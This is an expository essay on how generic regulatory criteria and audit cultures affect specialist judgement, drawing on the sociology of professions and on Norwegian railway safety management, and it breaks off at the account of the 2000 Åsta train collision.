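# Regulators' Generic Criteria and the Erosion of Specialist Judgement

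## What generic criteria ask for and what specialist judgement adds

Generic criteria are requirements that a regulator writes for many sites, systems or cases, and that an inspector can check without deep knowledge of any one of them. Examples include rules that every workshop must display a hazard sign in certain colours, that an assessment must be finished by a deadline, or that every company must keep a written safety plan. Specialist judgement is a trained practitioner's decision about a particular case. It draws on knowledge that nobody has fully written down, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is sicker than the readings suggest.

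Most regulation uses both generic criteria and specialist judgement. In recent decades the balance has moved towards criteria and the audit of records, and some researchers think specialists have lost something as a result. In *When safety science meets the practitioners*, Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen explore the possibility that safety management built on generic principles and international standards pushes aside what practitioners know about their own system, rather than adding to it as is usually assumed. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether it leads to harm.

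### What a specialist knows and cannot say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in skilled practice but cannot fully state as rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she does it. He argued that we attend to a whole while relying on its parts, and that we cannot rely on a part and attend to it at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke.

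Polanyi found the same structure in expert recognition. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a student has to learn at the bedside how to apply the list. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. A witness who fails to recognise a photograph may still pick the man out at an identification parade. In roughly the same way, a checklist captures only part of what a specialist sees at a site.

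A skill can still be described in part. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and help in training, but he argued that instructions always leave a gap, which the learner has to close by her own effort.

How much a regulator could write down depends on the kind of knowledge involved. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is merely unstated, because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living within a group and sharing its sense of what is acceptable. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, illustrates this last kind with a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's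 work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be good enough. Collins holds that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee".

That last category is in dispute. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence concerns only social interaction, which does not establish that there are collective facts. A regulator probably does not need to settle this, since on either view newcomers acquire such knowledge by spending time with people who have it. The relational kind matters more in practice. If a hazard is missing from a checklist only because nobody asked the engineers, the regulator can fix the omission by asking them. But as Collins also notes, the three kinds feel alike to anyone who lacks them and usually occur together, so a regulator cannot easily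 tell whether adding items would ever make a checklist complete.

Knowledge is of little use at an inspection without permission to act on it. Discretion is the recognised freedom to depart from a rule, or to decide where no rule applies. People with the judgement to use discretion do not always have it. For example, an engineer may see that a speed limit is wrong for one junction but have no authority to change it.

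### Four kinds of regulation

Regulations differ in how much discretion they leave, and to whom. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 study from the US National Academies, sorts regulations by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target the harm itself or one link in the chain that leads to it.

Prescriptive rules specify particular measures, such as the type of valve to fit, the interval between equipment inspections, or the grade of steel for a pipeline. Almost anyone can check whether a site follows them. Regulators draw on specialist knowledge when they draft the rules, but specialists on site have little to do except notice where a rule does not fit. Such rules work best where a hazard is well understood and much the same everywhere.

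Outcome targets specify a result and let specialists choose how to achieve it. For example, a factory may have to keep its sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit, or a building may have to empty within a set time. US carmakers must reach a set average fuel economy across their fleets, but their engineers decide how to trade weight against engine size. The specialists have no say, however, over what the target measures or omits.

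Where regulators require a management system, a company must study its own hazards, choose controls, write them into a plan, train its staff and audit the result. A regulator can then audit these documented arrangements, known as a safety management system, instead of the work itself. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe this as a shift of discretion from the government to the regulated firm. However, that discretion may stay with the firm's managers and not reach its specialists. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in a second paper with the same title, also point out that it is unclear what counts as "good management". An auditor can confirm that a hazard analysis exists, but needs to know the work to judge whether the analysis is any good.

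Broad principles state a purpose in general, qualitative terms. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) takes as its main example the eleven principles of the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, which required firms to act with integrity and with skill, care and diligence. Principles apply everywhere, but checking them requires judgement, so they meet only half of the definition of generic criteria. They formally leave the specialist the most room but may leave much less in practice, because firms that cannot tell what an enforcer will accept tend to play safe. Black also cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that regulators make rules less rigid and principles more precise. The wording of a regulation is therefore weak evidence of how much discretion anyone has under it.

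Practitioners seem to want both rules and principles. In *Guided by principles or rules*, Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff held three workshops and three rounds of surveys with 29 safety professionals, and framed 18 safety practices both as rules and as principles. The participants considered both forms essential, and rated the principles harder to put into practice but more effective, especially in complex situations. These ratings are opinions and are not backed by accident figures.

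### Why regulators choose generic criteria

Part of the case is fairness. Two sites in the same condition should get the same result whoever inspects them, and their owners should be able to work out beforehand what will count. Black reports that lawyers object to principles on these grounds, saying that principles give too little certainty and allow a regulator to act retrospectively.

Standardising tasks also lets an authority compare performance between sites and check compliance without investigating each local setting, as Almklov and colleagues describe, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter. This saves labour, which matters to an authority with thousands of sites and few people who know any of them in depth. A generalist with a form can visit sites that a specialist never would, and this may well do more good than leaving them unvisited, even if the visits are imperfect.

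Porter also treats standardisation as a way to exclude personal judgement, which is an advantage for a regulator worried about favouritism. An inspector who must record ten findings will struggle to favour a friend if a colleague can repeat the check the next week. Auditability, which means leaving records that an outsider can verify, also protects honest inspectors because they can show why they failed a powerful company.

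Another reason for outside standards is distrust of people who police themselves. Black notes that the US association of insurance commissioners blamed the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American savings institutions, on a move to principles, and that critics expect firms under principles to drift towards doing the minimum. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time), gives reasons not to rely on an industry's self-regulation: developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and some of the harm falls on other people. Both reasons also apply to a profession that hears complaints against its own members. The colleagues who judge a complaint may depend on the accused for work, while the client bears the harm. Where a profession has protected a bad practitioner before, an outside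 standard gives the next complainant something to cite.

Regulators also have less public-spirited motives. In 1992 Britain's Securities and Investments Board issued ten principles that bound every authorised firm. According to Black, the Board's main motive was to establish its power over the self-regulatory bodies that shared its field. The public-spirited reasons are still good ones, and they do not assume that specialists are generally right. In several fields, simple formulas have matched or beaten expert prediction.

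### An invented inspection

This case and its numbers are invented. An inspector visits chemical warehouses with a list of ten items. Each item is worth one point, and eight points is a pass.

Site A passes with nine points out of ten, losing one for an out-of-date notice. Under a dripping pipe in its back room, staff have stacked a substance that reacts violently with water, and no item on the list covers this. Site B fails with seven points because of an unsigned training log, a sign in the wrong colour and an equipment check that was three days late, although nothing at the site is likely to hurt anyone.

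*From Principles to Rules* describes the same pair of errors in decisions about which AI systems a law should cover. Too narrow a scope misses dangerous systems (false negatives), and too wide a scope catches harmless ones (false positives). A regulator can often trade one error for the other by moving a threshold, but here no pass mark can fail Site A and pass Site B, because Site A has the higher score. If the regulator added an eleventh item about storage, Site A would score nine out of eleven and still pass unless that item were compulsory. Even a compulsory storage item would not catch the next unlisted hazard.

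If the inspector may override the score, she fails Site A and passes Site B, and she is right both times. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act gives inspectors a basis for acting on a hazard like Site A's. It requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, whether or not those hazards appear on a list.

Over many visits, letting inspectors override the score can reduce errors but make results less consistent. Suppose two inspectors each assess the same 100 sites and fill in the form identically. If they use the score alone, they agree on every site but get 12 wrong, passing four dangerous sites and failing eight safe ones. If they can override the score, each changes ten results, eight rightly and two wrongly, so each inspector's errors fall from 12 to 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. But if only six of the ten overrides are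 common to both, each inspector changes four results that the other leaves alone. They then disagree at eight sites, where the result depends on which inspector visited.

More generally, if an inspector makes *k* overrides and a share *p* of them are right, the number of errors changes by *k*(1 − 2*p*). Overrides reduce errors whenever she is right more than half the time. This count treats all errors as equally bad, which is too simple. Suppose three of her eight correct overrides catch dangerous sites, and both of her wrong ones pass dangerous sites that would have failed on the score alone. Total errors still halve, but the number of dangerous sites that pass falls only from four to three.

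A regulator can keep the override and still limit the inconsistency it causes. It might let the inspector fail a site that passed but never pass one that failed. That deals with Site A and prevents favouritism, but an inspector could still fail a site over a grudge, and the rule does nothing for Site B. The regulator might also require written reasons and a second signature. Or it might use the score only as a filter, as the European Union's AI Act does with computing power. *From Principles to Rules* explains that the Act picks out general-purpose models by a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk, so developers above the threshold must then carry out fuller risk assessments. Filters save specialists time, but a dangerous case on the wrong side of the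 line, such as Site A with its nine points, never reaches them.

### Four possible effects

People who say criteria erode expertise may mean any of four things. Displacement occurs when the criteria decide cases that the specialist used to decide, as when an inspector who would once have shut Site A now writes down nine and leaves. Loss of standing means that specialists keep their knowledge but lose authority, rank or the chance to be heard. Loss of skill means that specialist judgement declines because nobody practises, teaches or recruits for it any longer. The fourth meaning is worse outcomes for the people the criteria were meant to protect.

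Each of these can happen without leading to the next. A specialist whose cases go to a checklist may write the checklist, train its users and hear the appeals, and end up with more standing than before. Specialists can also lose standing while keeping their skill. Almklov and colleagues quote a seafarer on an offshore supply vessel who complained that the expression "good seamanship" had died out because everything has to go on a list. He evidently still knew what good seamanship was, but missed being allowed to use it.

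Skill takes longer to disappear, and Polanyi's account suggests how it might. If students learn diagnosis only by practising it under a teacher, using criteria to settle routine cases leaves novices with fewer cases to practise on. An employer can prevent that, for instance by having trainees record their own verdict before they see the score. A skill can also disappear without harming anyone, because the hazard has gone or the criteria do the job better. Outcomes can also worsen without any loss of judgement, rank or skill if paperwork takes time away from the work.

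Each effect therefore needs its own evidence.

| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Case records in which the specialist and the criterion disagreed, and the criterion prevailed | A thicker rulebook |
| Loss of standing | Changes in reporting lines, pay, seats on decision-making bodies, or whose objection can stop the work | Complaints about paperwork |
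| Loss of skill | Lower scores by later cohorts on the same test cases; training courses that close; job advertisements that drop the requirement | Older practitioners' low opinion of younger ones |
| Worse outcomes | More deaths, injuries or failures than at similar sites without the criteria, or than the earlier trend would predict | A single disaster, or a change in compliance scores |

Worse outcomes are the hardest of the four to establish. Regulators often bring in new criteria just after a disaster, when accident rates would probably have fallen anyway, and they seldom leave a comparable group of sites under the old arrangements.

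## How sociologists explain the loss of professional discretion

Sociologists have several explanations for why specialists lose discretion when employers and regulators adopt generic criteria. Some consider who else could use a profession's knowledge once it is written down. Others focus on outsiders' distrust of experts, or on the records that auditors need. These explanations lead to different predictions about the four effects, and some researchers expect standards to strengthen expertise.

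### Knowledge that outsiders can use

In 1970 the French sociologists Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille divided the work of any occupation into technicality, which practitioners can state as rules and pass on, and indeterminacy, which they attribute to judgement, talent or experience. Indeterminacy overlaps with what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. They argued that professions have a high ratio of indeterminacy to technicality. Neither quantity has a unit, so the ratio can't be calculated, but it gives a way to compare occupations.

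Jamous and Peloille's example was the reform of French university hospitals. *Forming a Medical Work-Object* (2017) describes the plan at the core of the 1958 reform, Professor Robert Debré's proposal that hospitals give newly qualified doctors a real practical education. According to Jamous and Peloille, the senior clinicians who dominated the old system had defended their position by appealing to clinical talent, which laboratory scientists could not claim.

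Traynor, Boland and Buus (2010), in *Autonomy, evidence and intuition*, describe the resulting dilemma. If doctors account for their work by citing rules anyone can read, other groups can see how to check the work and may step in to control it. If doctors stress private judgement, they keep outsiders away, but another group can then claim that its judgement is just as good. Generic criteria increase technicality, so on this account they should displace doctors and lower their standing. Jamous and Peloille's ratio does not imply that skill will decline or that patients will suffer.

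Traynor and colleagues report that critics in the 1970s complained that the ratio might describe either the work itself or the way professionals talk about it. The difference matters because a profession has a motive to exaggerate how indeterminate its work is. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Introduction*, cite the sociologist Magali Larson's idea of a "professional project", in which an occupation tries to turn scarce knowledge into secure pay and position. If some of the indeterminacy is exaggerated for this purpose, writing down the rules may remove the profession's mystique without making any decision worse.

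Traynor and colleagues used the ratio to interpret three focus groups, held in 2008 with 26 nurses taking further courses at a London university. The nurses described both guidelines and instinct as useful, but treated their own experience as the final arbiter. One nurse mentioned guidance against sponging a child with tepid water, issued by NICE, the body that produces clinical guidelines in England. The nurse felt able to tell parents that the guideline did not recommend sponging, but not to forbid it. The researchers were studying how nurses present themselves as professionals and did not check these accounts against practice, so the study cannot show how often a guideline overrode a nurse's judgement.

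In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott focused on competition between occupations. Each profession has a jurisdiction, an accepted claim to deal with a certain kind of problem, and other occupations may try to take it. Professional work consists of diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. If the reasoning becomes so routine that each diagnosis leads straight to a treatment, someone with less training can do the job, and employers have a reason to hire that person instead.

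One of Abbott's examples is librarianship. A review of his book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes how codification degraded cataloguing, once an esoteric skill. With shared rules and printed catalogue cards, a clerk could do much of the work that had required a librarian. However, Abbott's history also includes the invention of the school librarian, which gave the profession a new area of work. His account therefore predicts displacement, but loss of standing only where a profession fails to find other work.

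Abbott thought that abstract knowledge protected a profession. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his observation that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics. But only an occupation with a body of abstract knowledge can redefine its problems, defend them from "interlopers" and take on new ones. Doctors did this when they began to treat alcoholism as a disease.

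This defence differs from the one Jamous and Peloille described, because a theory can be written down. A rival who has the checklist but not the theory will not know what to do when the checklist fails. If Abbott is right, a regulator could codify much of a specialist's routine without weakening her position, as long as she still understands why the routine works and her rivals do not.

### Who controls the work

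Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist of medicine, was more concerned with managers and customers than with rival professions. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) he distinguished three ways of organising work. In a market, customers decide what they want and whom to pay for it. In a bureaucracy, managers divide up and supervise the work. Under professionalism, members of the occupation control training, decide who may practise, and judge one another's work.

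Freidson compared professionals with the workers in Adam Smith's pin factory. Both specialise, but a pin-maker repeats one small operation, while a doctor meets cases that vary and has to use discretion. Generic criteria suit the pin factory because they let a manager plan and check work that she does not do herself. A manager who applies such criteria to doctors assumes that cases vary less than they do.

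Freidson expected loss of standing to lead to further damage. Professions teach their own recruits and develop their own knowledge, so an occupation that loses control of its work may also lose the means to maintain its skill. He also feared worse outcomes, because professionals who depend on an employer find it harder to put a client or the public first. These predictions are broad and hard to test. Freidson's three logics are pure types, and most hospitals and law firms mix all of them.

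Champy's *Editorial* places Freidson's earlier work in a tradition that criticised how professionals used their autonomy. In the 1970s Freidson studied a group medical practice and found that the doctors were reluctant to discipline colleagues for poor work. In the 1980s he argued that medicine was dividing into an elite, who wrote the guidelines and ran the organisations, and ordinary practitioners, who had to comply. A profession can therefore keep its standing while most of its members lose discretion.

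The British sociologist Julia Evetts distinguishes two forms of professionalism. In occupational professionalism, practitioners answer mainly to colleagues, clients trust them, and their own associations enforce a code of ethics. In organisational professionalism, managers set targets, standardise procedures and review performance, and they describe compliance as being professional. Evetts points to the use of the word in mission statements and recruitment campaigns. Staff may like being called professional and not notice that their employer now decides what the word means.

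Evetts's account predicts displacement that is easy to miss, because the specialist keeps her title and perhaps her salary. Muzio and Kirkpatrick offer some support for the general trend, noting that organisations have in some cases become more important in shaping professional identities and regulation. But the French sociologist Champy points out that researchers have done very little work on how the two kinds of professionalism differ in knowledge and practice. Evidence that managers talk differently about professionalism does not show that they have changed what professionals know or do.

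### Experts who choose rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that weak authority is often the reason experts adopt fixed criteria, whereas in the accounts so far it is the result. Experts whose authority is secure seldom tie themselves to fixed calculations. Experts whom powerful outsiders distrust do so because a result that follows from a published rule does not seem to depend on anyone's opinion. Porter calls this kind of rule-following "mechanical objectivity".

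One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and flood defences. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs, and at first the Corps had considerable latitude in estimating both. Railways and electricity companies that stood to lose from its projects challenged its figures, and so did rival federal agencies. The engineers responded by making their methods for estimating costs and benefits more uniform and explicit.

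Porter contrasts the US Army Corps of Engineers with French state engineers, who also calculated costs and benefits. The French engineers' elite training and secure place in government let them treat the result as one consideration among several. In the 1850s, when a parliamentary committee wanted life insurance companies to publish standard accounts, British actuaries similarly insisted that only a skilled person's judgement could establish whether a company was sound.

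Porter's account predicts that rules will displace professional judgement, but that experts will accept this to protect their standing. This makes some apparent evidence of harm hard to interpret. If a survey found that the occupations with the most rules had low status, the rules might have lowered it, or those occupations might have adopted rules because their status was already low. To tell which, a researcher would need to know each occupation's status before the rules were introduced.

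A formula does not remove judgement altogether, since somebody has to choose which benefits to count and how to value them. It is also unclear whether formulas lead to better or worse outcomes. A formula that leaves out a river's beauty may lead to a bad dam, but it may also prevent a worse one that a powerful senator wanted for his state.

### Work that an auditor can check

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about public services in *The Audit Society* (1997). He claimed that British governments since the 1980s had spread the methods of financial audit to hospitals, schools and universities. As with safety management systems, the auditor examines records and internal controls instead of the work itself, and the organisation rearranges its work to produce records and controls that can be audited.

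Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, observes that academic audit in British universities concerns the institution's provision for education more than the education of the students. A department can show an auditor its course outlines and feedback forms much more easily than it can show that a seminar changed how somebody thinks.

Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In decoupling, an organisation keeps the audit apart from the work, for instance by appointing an officer or setting up a unit to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, the values that make auditing possible spread into the work, and people come to judge it by what they can document.

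Under decoupling, specialists still make the decisions, so little displacement occurs, although the paperwork costs money and may give outsiders false assurance. Colonisation causes displacement, and skills could be lost if newcomers learn only the documented part of the job. Almklov and colleagues explain a similar loss with a theory of model monopoly, in which people who must argue in another party's terms tend to lose influence.

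Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds a case between the two, in which an organisation may carry out a procedure exactly as it promised although nobody knows whether the procedure serves its purpose. This is most likely when the purpose is vague, as with diversity or respect. Power also cites behavioural studies in which excessive control weakened people's good motives and led them to act more selfishly, which is one way outcomes could get worse.

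In *Audit Culture Revisited*, Shore and Wright (2015) argue more generally that audit procedures undermine professional autonomy and have unanticipated and dysfunctional consequences. Critics of the theory have mainly disputed whether audit typically has these effects or only sometimes does.

### Maltby's critique

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, first objects that Power never defines an audit. In the 1994 paper she discusses, he argued that how people use the idea of audit matters more than what different audits are. This lets him count medical, environmental and financial audits as examples of a single trend. Maltby adds the examples of a personal trainer who offers a "diet audit" and a school project in which children audit their snacks. If everything called an audit counts as one, the growth of audit may be little more than wider use of the word.

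She also thinks his history is wrong. Power treats company audit as the model that governments later exported to the public sector, but the English Exchequer was already auditing accounts in the twelfth century. In the municipal corporations that grew up after the Industrial Revolution, auditors elected by ratepayers competed for work with government-appointed auditors and professional accountants. When the corporations disappeared in 1974, a third of them still had elected or government-appointed auditors.

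Some of Maltby's examples show people using audit to hold the powerful to account. In the mid-nineteenth century the cotton companies of Oldham had many small local shareholders, each with one vote. They chose amateur auditors from among themselves, and the local newspapers printed the accounts. In 1997 an audit that Nike had paid for revealed lethal dangers to its employees in Vietnam. Maltby complains that Power's theory does not allow for people like these, who want more effective audits and would benefit from them.

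Her most serious objection concerns evidence. She quotes Power's 2003 statement that the challenge was to focus research on "the evidence of negative consequences", and adds that he found rather little. She also reports that Hood and colleagues (2004) studied public sector management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They called the theory of an audit explosion "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable".

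Maltby ends by describing the complaints about audit as "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This is the weakest part of her critique. Experts may well resent being checked, but their resentment is not evidence for or against their complaints. Her objections about definition and history also don't refute Power's claim that audits reshape the work being audited, since they could do so in a hospital even if the Exchequer had been holding audits for eight hundred years.

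### Why cases of harm cannot show how common harm is

Sampling on the dependent variable means choosing cases by the outcome the researcher wants to explain. Hood and colleagues had in mind the growth of audit, which looks universal to anyone who studies only the places where it grew. The same problem affects claims that audit damages professional judgement.

Imagine three countries, each with 1,000 organisations that have audits and 1,000 similar ones that do not. The numbers are invented.

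| Country | Judgement declined, with audit | Judgement declined, without audit | What is true there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | Audit makes no difference |
| B | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Audit does harm, but rarely |
| C | 600 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | Audit usually does harm |

A researcher who looks for 20 audited organisations where judgement has declined can find them in any of these three countries. Her case studies might read the same in each country, and all 20 would show harm because she chose organisations where it had occurred.

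She could do better by randomly sampling all the organisations where judgement had declined, with or without audits. Half of these organisations would have audits in Country A, compared with 83 per cent (50 out of 60) in Country B and 92 per cent (600 out of 650) in Country C. The figures for B and C are close, although an audited organisation has a 5 per cent chance of suffering harm in B and a 60 per cent chance in C.

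The researcher has estimated the probability that a harmed organisation has audits, P(audit | harm), when she wanted the probability that an audited organisation suffers harm, P(harm | audit). Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(harm | audit) = P(audit | harm) × P(harm) / P(audit)

A researcher needs to know how common harm is among organisations in general, and she cannot learn this from a sample made up entirely of harmed organisations. Adding a comparison group of unharmed organisations would let her see whether audit raises the odds of harm, but she would still need the overall rate of harm to work out how often audited organisations are harmed.

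Case studies of harm are still useful. A single good one refutes the claim that audit never damages judgement, and it can show how the damage happened. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, Shore and Wright (2026) say they aim to trace the history of one form of governance and make it visible, not to compare audit cultures as separate entities. That aim is reasonable, but cases chosen for it cannot also show how often audit damages judgement.

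### Power's answer

Power has accepted that criticism of his theory needs an answer. *Afterword* (Power, 2022) asks whether digital surveillance requires changes to the theory, and a 2026 essay extends his interest in auditing to algorithms. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up three weaknesses that critics had found in the 1997 book. The book concentrated on the United Kingdom, tended to sample on the dependent variable, and had no theory of how the effects of audit persist and change. Power responds with a model of the audit trail, which the 2019 paper sets out in detail.

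An audit trail is a chain of records that lets someone trace a reported figure back to its source. It begins with what Power calls primary traces, such as a tick on a checklist or an entry in a daybook. The organisation then combines these traces into an account of its performance, and perhaps a ranking. The model is meant to explain why people who think such records crude still produce more of them.

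At first people comply with a new recording requirement because they must, and they openly criticise it. As the recording becomes routine, it takes up more of their attention, and critics start trying to improve the measure instead of getting rid of it. Eventually people treat the records as the facts about their performance and begin keeping them in new areas unprompted. Power attributes the change to a conflict between "push", people's resistance to a crude description of their work, and "pull", the attraction of seeing their performance recorded and recognised.

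He illustrates this with a story he calls "not entirely fictional". A chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work has helped his company. She is pleased but thinks little more about it. Then her university has to report on the impact of its research, and her dean encourages her to write a case study with the email as evidence. She is deeply sceptical, but the case study gets the highest score and the dean congratulates her. Soon she is advising colleagues on impact and seeking out similar emails.

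The researcher still makes her own decisions, but her idea of good research has shifted towards what the university can document. If she now chooses projects for the emails they are likely to generate, displacement has occurred with her full cooperation, and asking her whether she feels constrained would not reveal it.

Power also expects the process to move faster when the records fit work that people already do, because they resist less. Airline pilots, for example, accept checklists because pilots usually design them and because ticking off an item is part of preparing the aircraft as well as a record. He expects fear of blame to speed up the process too. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on company reporting, and firms documented their internal controls in far more detail than the law required.

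The status of the people who keep the records also matters. Risk managers and compliance officers gain influence when directors need them to satisfy a regulator. A diversity officer may have much less influence if the only evidence of her year's work is attendance certificates from a half-day training session.

This answers the objection that Power had no mechanism. It does much less to answer the objection about sampling, because a model of how something happens does not show how often it happens, and his main illustration is another British university. But researchers could test the model's predictions on organisations chosen without regard to how they turned out. For instance, it implies that resistance should fade faster where staff fill in records every day than where they do so once a year.

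In the 2019 paper, Power also moves away from the idea that audit is bound to do harm. He argues that a value such as fairness or sustainability may have little weight in an organisation until someone finds a way to record it. The records will be crude, but managers can act on them. He concludes that the problems of audit are better seen as trade-offs between the risks and benefits of measuring what an organisation values.

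### Standards that need experts

The sociologist Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg, a Dutch health care researcher, go further in defence of standards. Their book *The Gold Standard* (2003) examines evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on research findings and written guidelines. They argue that standards depend on expertise rather than simply replacing it, because experts must write a guideline and skilled staff must make it work on a particular ward with a particular patient.

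In an earlier study, Timmermans and Berg looked at protocols for resuscitating patients and for testing cancer treatments. Doctors and nurses constantly adapted these protocols to the circumstances, which Timmermans and Berg did not regard as a failure of standardisation. The protocols could coordinate work across many hospitals because staff in each one had the skill to adjust them, and following them rigidly would often have brought the work to a halt.

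Standards can also strengthen a profession. *The Gold Standard* describes the case of Dutch insurance physicians, who assess whether people are too ill to work and so qualify for benefits. Critics had accused them of deciding inconsistently and too generously. Guidelines gave them a recognised method and a way to justify their conclusions, and so a better claim to be experts. As with Porter's army engineers, the rules followed distrust, but the Dutch doctors gained standing and still had to judge each claimant.

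Timmermans later developed the argument with the American sociologist Steven Epstein in *A World of Standards but Not a Standard World* (2010), a review of research on standards in many fields. They argue that the effects of standardising depend on who designs a standard and how people apply it, and that standardising is neither good nor bad in itself. A standard that leaves some room to adapt it may work better than a very strict one. New standards also create work for people who know how to write, interpret and revise them.

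On this account, criteria displace some specialists' decisions while raising the standing and skill of others, who may not be the same people. Freidson's division within medicine is therefore still possible. A professor on a guideline committee gains influence, while a doctor on a night shift has one more document to justify her decisions against. Power's pilots avoid this split because pilots also design the checklists.

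The evidence for this more hopeful view is limited in the same way as the evidence for the audit society. The Dutch case shows that guidelines can raise a profession's standing, but not that they usually do. It also does not show that sick people received fairer decisions, even though doctors gained a stronger claim to expertise. To find out how often each result occurs, researchers would have to follow every occupation that received new standards in a given period, including the uneventful cases that nobody has had reason to write about.

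## Norwegian railways and coastal shipping under generic safety management

In the 1990s, regulators introduced generic safety management to Norway's railways and coastal shipping. Almklov and colleagues use the two cases to illustrate how this approach can push aside practitioners' knowledge, not to measure how often this happens, and they invite others to look for counter-examples.

### A railway that ran on its rulebook

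Norway's first public railway opened in 1854 with technology and safety rules imported from Britain. Norwegian State Railways (NSB) came to own the tracks, run the trains and regulate traffic safety. Its staff amended the rules after accidents and changes in technology, and the rulebook grew long and complicated.

*Sikkerhet på skinner* (Rosness, 2008) describes a recent edition of the rules as a red booklet of just over 200 pages in eight-point type. Drivers, dispatchers and traffic controllers have to pass periodic exams on it, and they argue about its provisions over their packed lunches. Trains cannot swerve and may need half a kilometre or more to stop, so the staff's lives and other people's depend on everyone reading the rules correctly. Rosness thinks this is an important reason for the staff's interest.

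Railway staff had written down much of what they knew, so the old system did not leave safety to unwritten judgement. But their rules were about trains, and an outsider would have struggled to tell a good one from a bad one. The conflict that followed was largely between these specific rules and generic ones.

When the old system was at its strongest, the head of NSB's safety office reported directly to the managing director and had far more influence than an ordinary staff manager. Around 1960, one head of the office wrote a history of railway safety with a maxim for each chapter, such as "No safety without a clear track". Another maxim was that absolute safety does not exist, and the railway's accidents support it. Rosness reports that misunderstandings in directing trains contributed to major accidents in 1921 and 1940. *The Åsta Train Crash, its Precursors and Consequences, and its Investigation*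 (Halvorsrud, 2002) mentions another accident in 1975 that killed 27 people.

### How the safety office lost its rank

In 1993 NSB appointed a Director of Health, Safety and Environment in response to a new legal requirement for companies to run their own internal controls. The appointment moved the head of the safety office two tiers down the hierarchy and ended his direct access to the managing director.

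Two trains collided at Nordstrand the same year. In a memo, the new director described NSB's safety culture as unclear, technologically conservative and poorly integrated with the company's HSE philosophy. The director also asked an independent research institute to investigate, bypassing NSB's accident commission, which the head of the safety office led. The director had a reasonable case for this, since the office would otherwise have been investigating a failure of its own rules.

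In 1996 the government split NSB into a train operator and an infrastructure owner, the Norwegian National Rail Administration, and set up a separate regulator, the Norwegian Railway Authority (Statens jernbanetilsyn). The regulator initially hired only two people with a background in railway safety. Its first two managing directors and many of its staff had worked on safety in the petroleum industry. At the end of 1999 it had only nine permanent employees.

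The regulator chose to audit safety management systems instead of writing detailed rules and inspecting the railway against them. This probably suited its small staff, who had little railway experience. In one of two major audits in 1998 and 1999, the regulator concluded that the Rail Administration had no visible safety management system. New regulations in 1999 required one, and the Rail Administration hired two consultants to develop it.

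The resulting Safety Handbook came out in 2000. Most of its requirements concerned either processes, such as carrying out a risk analysis before a technical or organisational change, or outcomes, such as the level of risk the railway would accept.

### Model monopoly

Almklov and colleagues explain the weak position of practitioners with the Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten's idea of a model monopoly. Information is useful only to people who have the concepts to make sense of it, and in a model monopoly people have to discuss a subject in terms that only one party has mastered. Bråten calls that party "model-strong" and the others "model-weak". A model-weak party may know a great deal about the subject and still lose the argument.

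Suppose a signalling engineer who wants to object to a new track layout has to fill in a form with the probability and consequences of each hazard. She knows from experience that drivers misread signals placed on that kind of curve, but she has no figures, and the layout will look safe if she leaves the boxes blank.

Teaching the weaker party to use the model may not help. Bråten argued that people taught this way tend to accept the stronger party's view of what matters, while the stronger party gets better at predicting their responses. The model monopoly also limits the stronger party, which sees only what its own concepts allow. His proposed remedies include redefining the subject, bringing in rival sources of knowledge, and developing the weaker party's knowledge on its own terms.

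The 1993 memo fits this account, because the safety office could answer the charge of poor integration with the HSE philosophy only by arguing about that philosophy. But a model monopoly is hard to identify from outside. According to Almklov and colleagues, perhaps its most important symptom is an apparent absence of tension, and people who agree for good reasons also show little tension.

### The collision at Åsta

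On 4 January 2000 two trains collided on the Røros line, a largely rural route north of Hamar. According to the public inquiry's report, *Åsta-ulykken, 4. januar 2000* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 2000), the northbound train was due to wait at Rudstad station until 13:10 to let the southbound train pass, but left at 13:07. The signalling log indicates that it did not have a green light.

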